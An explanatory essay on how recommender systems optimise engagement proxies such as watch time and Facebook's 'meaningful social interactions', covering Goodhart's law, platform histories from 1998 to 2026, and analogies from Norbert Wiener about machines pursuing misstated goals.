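# Can Ordinary Technology Work Against Its Users Without Catastrophe?

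## What it means for a system to work against its users

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a product sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the videos listed beside the one now playing, or the goods on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query; a feed fills when the user opens the app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define its subject.

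Companies tune these systems to raise certain numbers, many of which measure how much people use the product. Critics have warned for more than two decades that such numbers can rise while users get less of what they want for themselves. Some researchers fear that more powerful AI could pursue the wrong goal, and they see this as a small, present-day case of that problem. Others answer that a feed has no goals, and that people who scroll for an hour have shown what they want. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by a few terms.

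### Objectives, proxies and engagement

A system's objective is the quantity its makers build or tune it to increase. A company that runs a feed has broad aims, such as earning advertising revenue and keeping users content enough to come back. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that such aims are of little use when software has to pick one post for one person at one moment. Nobody has a good way to trace that decision to its effect on revenue or contentment months later. Engineers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure.

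The usual proxy is engagement, meaning measured use of the product, such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Under this definition, people can be wrong about the correlation.

Platforms rely on engagement because it produces so much data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Platforms could use surveys to ask the same person whether any of it was worth the time, but surveys reach only a small fraction of users and can include only a few questions for each.

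### One ranking step

The companies keep many details private, but the general design is public knowledge. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) from company posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. A moderation stage first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts possibly millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores and sorts these, and a last stage adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

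Ranking is the core of the process. For each candidate, a statistical model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers have trained that model on records of past behaviour. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that kind of reaction, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

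The items then appear in order of score. The social network X (2026) gives the same formula, with fifteen predicted actions, in the description of its published code. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on the weights. Suppose that, if each were shown a thousand times to similar users, post A would get 50 likes and 40 comments, and post B would get 100 likes and 10 comments.

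| | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments weighted 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |

With equal weights, B ranks first. With comments weighted 15, A ranks first by a wide margin, though nothing about the users has changed. The order flips once a comment counts for more than about 1.67 likes. The formula also gives a comment of thanks and a comment of abuse the same credit, unless someone adds a term to tell them apart. A weight of 15 is plausible. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the figures Twitter released in 2023 made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet.

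Staff may set the weights by hand, or have a second program search for the weights that best raise an overriding figure, such as the share of users who return. They also revise the weights. Thorburn and colleagues note that if designers enlarge the like button, people press it more and the company learns less from each press. They also caution against saying that systems "maximise engagement", because no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Scores also include terms that don't predict users' reactions, such as penalties for low-quality news or pages stuffed with advertising. Narayanan agrees that the engagement calculation may be a small part of the code, but regards it as the core of the logic.

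### In what sense software pursues a goal

A ranking formula has no beliefs or plans. It pursues engagement only in the sense that people and automated processes repeatedly adjust it to increase engagement.

During training, a program automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps so that its predictions match the recorded behaviour more closely. The target is accuracy, so correctly predicting that a user will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting a click. The system begins to favour engagement when the software sorts posts by predicted reaction and puts those most likely to be clicked at the top.

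The company's staff make the rest of the adjustments. In an A/B test, an engineer releases a proposed change to a random sample of users while a control group keeps the old version. If the chosen figures rise in the sample, the company usually releases the change to everyone. If some rise and others fall, teams negotiate. Stray and colleagues describe "guardrails", limits on how far a new feature may lower a figure that another team protects. Narayanan gives an example from Facebook, which in early 2021 trained a model to detect posts that users had called "bad for the world". The first version held such posts back, but people then opened the app less often, and the company released a weaker version. The aim of keeping up visits at the expense of the filter lay in the test and in the people who acted on its result, not in any line of code, so a description of the system that omits them misses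 much of what steers it.

One objection is that only the company has a goal, and the feed is its instrument. On this view, attributing goals to "the algorithm" makes a commercial decision look like a property of a machine.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, count an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, an approach they draw loosely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian heading for a crosswalk does better to assume that she wants to cross than to calculate the motion of her legs. A robot may be worth describing as an agent while it is running and as a piece of metal once it is scrapped. Korinek and Balwit call this definition shallow, and it does not imply that an agent has an inner life.

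By that standard, describing recommenders as having goals is sometimes useful. Narayanan thinks the advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus beneath news articles almost certainly come from optimising for clicks. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that an advertisement counts as a success if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the readers who leave in disgust aren't measured. Someone who knew this objective could have predicted such advertisements, which would have been hard to predict from knowing only that the companies involved wanted revenue and satisfied customers.

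The objection is stronger on responsibility. People chose the objective and keep it in place, and software cannot be held responsible for either decision. It is less clear how much control those people have over particular results. Narayanan believes that engineers have very little, though he grants that this is debatable.

Alignment is a relation between a system and a particular party, but the objection also treats it as a property of the system alone. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which applies ideas from AI alignment to recommenders, refers to the values of the "principal", the party on whose behalf a system acts. Whether a system is aligned depends on who that party is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, defines aligned systems as ones that match what "the people building them are seeking to achieve". By that definition,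 a feed that delivers the engagement its owner wants is aligned, regardless of how it affects its users.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish a system's direct alignment with its operator from its social alignment with everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. They class this as a failure of social rather than direct alignment, because the system did the job its operator gave it. Users don't fit neatly into either category, since they do not operate the feed and are only part of society. But the same reasoning extends to them, so a feed can do exactly what the company wants and still work against the people who use it.

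Misalignment is a lasting gap between what a company tunes a system to achieve and what a particular group of people wants. Here we judge a system by what its users want.

### Three kinds of preference

What users want is open to dispute. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A considered preference is what the person would want after thinking it over, knowing the relevant facts.

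Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a video in which a medical expert reminds people to get a flu shot, because the speaker does not look like her idea of a medical expert. She then stays with an angry video that she enjoys at the time and regrets later. Her revealed preference is for angry videos. To extend the example, suppose a survey then asks what she would like to see more of, and her stated preference is comedy, and nothing about health. If she later learned who the speaker was, and remembered the week she spent in bed last winter, she might wish that the app had shown her the reminder again. The feed would show her different videos depending on which of these three preferences it followed.

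Behaviour is useful but imperfect evidence of what people want. Economists often treat it as the best evidence, because choosing something means giving up alternatives, while people asked about their interests can overstate them. Stray and colleagues list several reasons why behaviour can mislead: biases in judgment, missing information, coercion, and expectations so low that a person settles for what is available. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) adds a reason particular to recommenders. She argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than deliberate ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behaviour will lean towards them. Lerman reports no new experiment, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found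 a similar gap between behaviour and preference on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking selected for them.

Unless another sense is named, "users' interests" here means their considered preferences, or what they would want after reflection. This sense best captures the complaint that a person got what she clicked on and was worse off for it. It is also the hardest to observe, and it invites paternalism because somebody has to judge what another person would want. Stray and colleagues give a hard case in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. Is the platform allowed, or even obliged, to refuse to show her the dieting videos she asks for? Considered preference does not answer that question, but it does show why her request alone cannot settle it.

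### Malfunction and misuse

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A bug that shows every user the same post is a malfunction, and fixing it restores the intended behavior. Lerman uses the term "functional misalignment" for systems that "perform as designed" but still diverge from what people value. A model that predicted engagement perfectly would have no errors to fix, but it would still be misaligned in this sense.

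Misalignment differs from ordinary inaccuracy in that it requires errors that lean in one direction and persist. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. Most recommendations therefore miss, but a miss is no sign that a system works against anyone.

A system can fail its operator even when its code runs correctly. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer named Ted wants a hiring program free of racial bias, so he removes race from the data. The program still makes biased decisions because it uses names and addresses that correlate with race. Ted has specified something other than what he meant, so the system is misaligned with its own operator.

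Misuse occurs when outsiders turn a product to their own ends, for example by running networks of false accounts. The boundary with misalignment is less clear here, because outsiders do best where the system's objective already favours them. The advertisers behind the fungus pictures learned what drew clicks and supplied it, without breaking into any system. Lerman treats misinformation and coordinated manipulation as symptoms of hostility that algorithms amplify. That causal claim is contested, and objectives can matter even if it is wrong. A practical way to separate misuse from misalignment is to ask whether the problem would persist if every outsider behaved honestly.

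### Where the gap comes from

One reason a system may work against its users is that its owner's interests conflict with theirs. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page primer, describes recommending as a process that ends with the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals". Those goals may well include the user's satisfaction. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) reports that the researchers Jannach and Zanker see the ideal recommender as one that creates value for all parties in parallel. But when another hour of viewing earns the owner advertising money and deprives the viewer of sleep, their interests conflict, and better measurement will not resolve that conflict.

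A poor proxy can lead a system away from what its users want even when its owner wants the same thing. A company may use time spent on an article to measure satisfaction with it, but if older people read more slowly, this measure overstates their satisfaction, as Stray and colleagues observe. A proxy can also mislead a company about its own interest. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

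The remaining source is feedback from the system to its users. What people see affects what they do, what they do becomes training data, and the data shape what they see next. Lerman illustrates the effect with MusicLab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, listed by number of earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get an early lead were more visible and drew more downloads, and a few came to dominate. Different songs rose to the top in groups that had started out identical. The researchers measured quality among participants who could not see the rankings, and found that it predicted success poorly. The download counts partly reflected the ranking's own earlier influence. Feedback may also change what people want, not just what they click on, which is known as preference shift.

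These sources can operate together, but they need different remedies. A better survey helps when the system relies on a poor proxy for users' interests, but it does little when the owner profits from the gap between the two.

### Goodhart's law

Measures often get worse once people act on them. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it "for control purposes". This is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

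*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of goal-directed systems, repeats a division by Manheim and Garrabrant into four mechanisms, each of which has a plausible counterpart in a feed:

- Regressional: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly lucky. The work's own example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Likewise, the video with the longest viewing time is probably not the one that viewers valued most.
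- Extremal: the relation holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Half an hour of viewing may indicate more enjoyment than ten minutes, while six hours in one night may indicate something else.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal. A bigger like button produces more likes without better posts.
- Adversarial: other people learn the measure and play to it. A former producer of social media for Fox News, whom Narayanan quotes, recalled posting divisive material on purpose because it drew comments.

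None of this proves that optimising a proxy must do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, and in particular on how often it is extreme. If the measure is M = G + D, where G is an item's real value to the user and D is the discrepancy, picking the items with the highest M selects for both high G and high D. When very large values of D are extremely rare, the top items may still be good. But if D has a "heavy tail", meaning that huge values occur occasionally, the very highest scores come mostly from D. For example, a video that plays all night to a sleeping viewer records eight hours of watch time but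 is worth nothing to her.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the simplifying assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when neither has a heavy tail. They also give an example in which only the discrepancy has a heavy tail and over-optimisation does occur. The theorems describe what follows from each kind of distribution, but only measurement can show which kind a given feed has, and this matters more as a company optimises harder.

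### Harm and catastrophe

Catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Anything less is harm, however grave, from a wasted evening to a death to which a product contributed. The distinction is based on scale and permanence, not on how much grief an outcome causes.

The definition of misalignment does not imply catastrophe, and accounts that predict one must also make assumptions about what a system can do and whether people can still correct it. According to Korinek and Balwit, misalignment becomes more dangerous as people delegate decisions more often, delegate decisions with higher stakes, and become less able to oversee the result. People delegate small choices to recommenders all day, but the stakes of any single choice are usually low, and a company that dislikes the effect of a weight in its recommender can change it.

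## How platforms came to maximise engagement, 1998–2026

Companies often change the weights in their recommenders, and several times they have replaced the measure those weights are meant to raise. They usually did so because the old measure had begun to reward something they did not want, such as misleading thumbnails. The evidence about their aims is uneven. Companies publish posts and papers that state objectives but also promote the product. In 2021 a former Facebook employee released internal documents. Outsiders have to infer much of the rest from what users saw.

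### Google's founders on advertising

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were graduate students at Stanford with a prototype search engine, Google, that covered at least 24 million web pages. They explained how it worked in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* and added an appendix headed "Advertising and Mixed Motives". They wrote that most commercial search engines relied on advertising, and that the goals of that business "do not always correspond to providing quality search to users".

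In their 1998 paper on the Google prototype, Sergey Brin and Larry Page noted that one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. They argued that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble defending that result to its advertisers. They expected engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users, and they wanted at least one competitive engine to stay in the academic world, where outsiders could inspect it.

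Google began selling advertisements in 2000. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) reprinted the appendix because he was seeing more advertisements in Google's results and because the company was under pressure to make money from its deals with AOL and YouTube.

Brin and Page described a conflict of interest between a search engine's owner and its users, but they did not foresee companies competing for people's time. A good search engine sends users away quickly, whereas a feed or video site can show more advertisements the longer people stay.

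### Netflix moves from ratings to viewing

In 2006, when Netflix still rented DVDs by post, it offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, Netflix gave contestants 100,480,507 real ratings to learn from, made by 480,189 users on 17,770 films. Each record held a user, a film, a date and a grade from one to five.

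*Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article from Caltech, describes the scoring of Netflix's contest. Teams predicted another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had kept back, and could submit once a day. The server calculated their root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring makes large errors count for more. A program that is off by one star on one film and two stars on another scores √((1 + 4) / 2), or about 1.58, though its average error is 1.5. The article adds that Netflix divided the hidden ratings at random into two sets and did not tell contestants which ratings were in which set. This made it harder to win by tuning a program to the scoreboard.

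A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos collected the Netflix Prize on 21 September 2009. Netflix chose not to use the winning algorithm, partly because its business had shifted from DVDs towards streaming. DVD customers picked a film days before watching it, and Netflix could not see whether they watched it. Streaming produced a record of every play. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's account from inside Netflix, reported that the company now used what members played, browsed and searched for, as well as their ratings.

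Ratings and viewing choices can conflict. A member might give five stars to a documentary about a famine, then watch a sitcom she has seen before on a Friday night. Her rating is close to a stated preference, while her choice on Friday is a revealed one. The prize also rewarded accurate predictions for every film, including two-star films that nobody would recommend, while a streaming service mainly needs the top of the list to be right.

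Netflix kept enjoyment as a goal. In *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations*, Lawler (2012) wrote that the company's engineers were trying to predict what a member would "both play and enjoy". Lawler also highlighted a company graph in which ratings and other refinements improved the rankings by more than 200% over a baseline. By 2012 Netflix attributed 75% of what people watched to recommendations of some kind, so the software's measure of success now shaped most viewing.

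### YouTube moves from views to watch time

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Few people watched the videos on it, and most viewing began with a search or a link from elsewhere. The company then built personal recommendations and judged them largely by clicks. It explained why in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*: "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch."

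By 2011 the company had found a flaw in counting views, which the same post illustrates with a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the match, but it shows a man in his bedroom talking about it. The next suggestion is another fan talking, and she reaches the footage only after several such clicks. If a site counts views, each unwanted video counts as much as the one she was looking for, so a video maker can get more views by promising footage than by having it.

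In March 2012, YouTube changed how it suggested videos to favour watch time. Views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). The company kept the change, and later announced in *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* that it had begun to rank search results in the same way.

YouTube explained the change to video makers that year in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It wrote that the old system had rewarded whatever attracted clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. The new system would count viewing across the whole visit, including any videos watched afterwards. Some makers had begun to shorten their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood,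 and that the target was how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session.

YouTube believed that people who watched more must be happier with what they had found. It also gave commercial reasons in the same post. More viewing meant more revenue for its partners, and YouTube wanted to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day. As evidence that the change had worked, it reported that people were clicking less and watching more. But it had designed the change to produce that result, so the figures could not show whether viewers were happier.

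Doubts about watch time grew over the following years. By 2015 YouTube had noticed sensational tabloid material on people's home pages and began to demote it. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The choice of measure mattered so much, according to the report, because YouTube used such figures to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff. YouTube was by then working on a measure called "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work.

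YouTube disputes part of the criticism. In its 2021 post it said that videos close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, were no more engaging on average than others, and that when it demoted tabloid-style material, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If so, the company did not have to choose between watch time and better videos, at least in that case. But these are YouTube's own figures, and an average over all viewers can rise while some people watch more of what they later regret. YouTube concedes in the same post that people do not always value what they watch. The writer describes staying up late with random videos when he could have been learning a language, and says YouTube now also uses surveys to estimate which viewing people value.

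### How the 2016 model estimates watch time

The most detailed official account of the watch-time objective came four years after the change, in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by Covington, Adams and Sargin of Google (2016). The paper describes a system with separate candidate and ranking stages. It explains that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish, so the ranking objective was generally a simple function of the watch time expected each time the site showed someone a video. Later writers have sometimes taken the paper to describe a system that maximises clicks, which was the objective YouTube had given up.

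The ranking model adapts logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Normally, the method would use examples of showings that did and did not lead to a click to estimate the odds of a click, which are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. The engineers weighted each showing that led to a click by the number of seconds the person then spent watching, and gave every other showing a weight of one. A 600-second view therefore counts 600 times as much as a showing without a click.

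*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out why this works. Suppose the site shows a video N times and gets k clicks, so that the click rate is p = k/N. If T is the viewing time from one showing, and is zero when nobody clicks, then the model learns

odds = total viewing time / (N − k) = (average of T) / (1 − p)

Because the click rate p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the odds are close to the average viewing time per showing. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* puts YouTube's click rate at around 0.01, which makes the error in this approximation about 1%.

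In a hypothetical pair of videos, Video A has a misleading thumbnail, so many people click on it, but most leave within half a minute. Fewer people click on Video B, but they stay for ten minutes.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 10 |
| Average viewing per click | 30 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Total viewing | 1,500 seconds | 6,000 seconds |
| Viewing per showing | 1.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
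| Odds that the model learns | 1,500 / 950 = 1.58 | 6,000 / 990 = 6.06 |

If the site ranked by clicks, A would beat B by five to one, but under the weighted model B wins by nearly four to one. The odds overstate A's true figure by about 5% and B's by about 1%, too little to affect the order. The shortcut would fail for a video that half of all people clicked on, because its score would be double the true value.

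Counting seconds watched deals with the bedroom tennis commentator, but it gives 600 seconds of a cookery lesson the same credit as 600 seconds of a quarrel that the viewer wishes she had skipped. It can also favour long videos. Someone who finishes a three-minute lesson contributes 180 seconds, while someone who gives up on a half-hour film after ten minutes contributes 600, though the lesson may have served its viewer better.

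In 2012 YouTube had told video makers that it wanted to reward videos that lengthened the whole visit, but the model's score covers only expected viewing of the video on offer. That score was therefore a proxy for viewing across a session, which was itself a proxy for the viewer's satisfaction.

### Facebook adopts "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had a different problem in 2017, when users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), the CNN reporter Rachel Metz reconstructed the company's response from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed to American regulators and Congress, and that news organisations called the Facebook Files or the Facebook Papers. In a little over a month at the end of 2017, staff created a new measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, for the News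 Feed, the site's main stream of posts.

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018 as a way to put posts from friends, family and groups first. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company had been "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform" and undervaluing people's interactions with one another. Publishers reacted badly. A Fortune columnist (2018) predicted that professional material would lose its place and said that Facebook would define what counted as "meaningful".

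It defined the term with points. The weights that staff settled on for the first half of 2018 were as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| A like | 1 |
| A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| A reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| A "significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

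Suppose that interactions between friends keep their full value, and a photograph gets 20 likes from friends. It earns 20 points. If four strangers each leave a five-word insult under another post, that post earns 4 × 30 × 0.3 = 36 points. The discount for strangers was supposed to favour friends and family, but in this example the large bonus for comments outweighs it.

Metz reports that Facebook based the weights partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries, which asked what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that who people interacted with mattered more than how, and many people put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting such feedback.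 The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is useful to a company whose users are posting less but is different from what readers find meaningful.

Outside researchers told Metz that Facebook had done too little groundwork. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the surveys did not appear to ask about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts thought such a change needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". He added that the premise of the measure did not hold in Myanmar, where people used Facebook more as a news service than as a place for friends. Facebook told CNN that before the launch it had run three tests on samples of users, each applying the new scale at a different strength.

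The change succeeded at first by the company's own standards. In a research note of November 2019, staff recorded that during 2018 it had raised likes and comments, daily users and revenue. It had also raised the time people spent on the feed, although Mosseri had presented it as a step away from time spent. Facebook adjusted the measure where it failed to produce growth. Staff found in April 2018 that it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing in more recommended video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of visits.

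### What staff reported about anger and politics

Some employees had begun to worry about the side effects within the first year. In November 2018 one of them circulated a memo headed "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The employee had found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The employee predicted that some publishers would do the right thing and others would make as much money as they could at their readers' expense, and compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value is not worth the long-term harm.

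The memo is better evidence about publishers' incentives than about MSI's effects. A contentious link may attract both clicks and angry comments however a company ranks its feed, so the correlation between them does not prove that MSI made anyone angrier. But it gives publishers a reason to provoke their readers, and under the new points each angry comment of five words also helped the post reach more people.

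Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had responded in this way. In a note of April 2019, staff recorded complaints from several parties that the change had made politics worse. The parties said that posts about policy no longer drew much engagement, so they published more attacks. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. This testimony is limited because the figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and parties have reason to blame someone else for that conduct. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and several independently blamed the same change.

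Staff also questioned ranking in general. In a May 2018 presentation quoted in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), an employee asked whether ranking was good, answered "Probably", and added that even asking felt slightly blasphemous at Facebook. An unnamed employee quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* argued that problematic content is often more engaging than other content, so a feed that ranks by engagement risks favouring it.

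### Fixes, and Facebook's reply

The documents record many attempts to fix the measure, and the history of the "angry" emoji is the clearest. According to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as worth five likes since introducing them, before the MSI change. It later cut "angry" to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would soon count for nothing, along with deleted comments and comments of a single character. The staff who wrote the July 2020 proposal had hesitated between zero and half a point for "angry", and had asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable". Concern about how the weight would look to outsiders therefore played some part, alongside any concern for users.

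The titles in Gizmodo's directory of the documents point to other work. Staff launched a change that used predicted anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking. They also studied how to filter bullying and "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes or comments, out of the measure, and tested limiting how far a post could spread through successive reshares. A title alone doesn't prove that the company adopted an idea its staff studied.

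Facebook rejected the full version of at least one fix, the filter for posts that users had called "bad for the world", because it reduced visits. It had shown the same concern about visits in its response to India's missing users in 2018. In both cases staff could change the objective when they disliked its effects, and a fall in visits was one of the effects the company most wanted to avoid.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, rejected critics' account of the documents. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the company had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She said that significant internal and external research had gone into it, and that staff continually revised the formula in response to new research and user feedback. The company told CBS News that changes to its ranking were not the source of the world's divisions, and cited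 research on partisan divisions that had grown for decades before Facebook existed. Gizmodo reported that Haugen's lawyers, in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, accused Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, of misleading investors by announcing that the company would favour meaningful interactions over engagement.

In its reply about divisions, Facebook answered a broader charge than its staff had made. Staff had written that the feed rewarded provocation and that publishers and parties were adapting to it, which could be true even if most polarisation has other causes. Facebook has a better point about how people read the documents. Platformer published a former employee's account of the company's "posting culture" and of why outsiders easily misread the leaks. A memo by one worried employee is not a company finding, but the point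 weights record a decision that the company made and put into effect.

### What companies publish now

X has gone furthest in publishing its ranking code. Twitter's 2023 release included numerical weights, and X published a new version in 2026 with the fifteen-action formula described earlier. The actions are all things people do while using the product, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author and lingering on a post. The closest to a request for the user's opinion is the "not interested" button. Anyone can therefore see from X's own description that its feed ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement. To work out which of two posts would rank higher, an outsider would also need the current weights and the trained model, both of which the company can change at any time.

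YouTube describes its system without giving a formula. In 2021 it mentioned more than 80 billion pieces of information, and signals whose importance varies from user to user. OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?*, an undated guide from a commercial vendor, quotes similar, more recent remarks by YouTube that time spent may matter more or less on a television and that likes may matter more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. A vendor's guide is weak evidence, but the remarks fit the company's earlier statements and may well be accurate. They are very hard to check, though, because almost any ranking would be consistent with them.

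Researchers have tried to infer how Facebook's algorithm works from what users do. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news over nearly a decade with a series of changes the company announced. In 2018 Facebook lowered the priority of posts from the media. Later it showed civic content less often and stopped recommending civic and political groups. The paper acknowledges that this kind of inference is difficult, partly because users and the ranking influence each other. Companies also tend to introduce changes gradually, often during elections or events such as the pandemic, when people's interest in news is shifting anyway.

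In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that algorithms and users together produce patterns such as negativity, and he warns against attributing them to only one of the two. He thinks researchers are not close to fully observing the feedback loops between them, because research methods are immature and the platforms give researchers too little access. Researchers can infer from reactions to news that fewer people are seeing it, but it is much harder to infer which number Facebook's engineers were trying to raise.

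## The analogies used to describe the problem, and where each fails

A Facebook employee compared the company's feed to fast food in a 2018 memo, and readers could understand the complaint without knowing how the feed ranked posts. Critics of automated systems used such analogies long before feeds existed. Each analogy carries assumptions about who is at fault and what would help. People who think of a feed as a slot machine will probably want limits on its use, while those who think of it as a broken navigation device will want a repair or a refund.

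Four questions help test these comparisons: who chose the goal, whether the user knows it has changed, whether the user can leave, and whether the harm grows as the system becomes more capable. A feed's goal is chosen by the company's staff. Users see the posts but not the ranking weights, so they seldom know which metric the ranking optimizes. They can close the app at any time, but if they leave for good, they may lose contact with friends who stay. A more capable feed predicts engagement better, and whether that helps or hurts users depends on how well engagement matches their interests.

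### Wishes granted to the letter

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can do more than its makers put into it, and so may not always stay under their control. His example was a checkers program that kept a record of past games, worked out which weighting of factors such as captured pieces and mobility went with winning, and then played with the new weighting. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. A platform relies on a similar principle when it uses a separate program to search for the ranking weights that bring the most users back.

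Wiener then turned to stories in which magic carries out commands literally. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and it is about to drown him when the master returns. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Factory machinery then kills his son, and an official from the factory brings him £200 as consolation. The man wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a vast stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

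Wiener thought these cases go wrong because the person giving the order does not state the whole purpose and cannot step in before the damage is done. He wrote that anyone in that position had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

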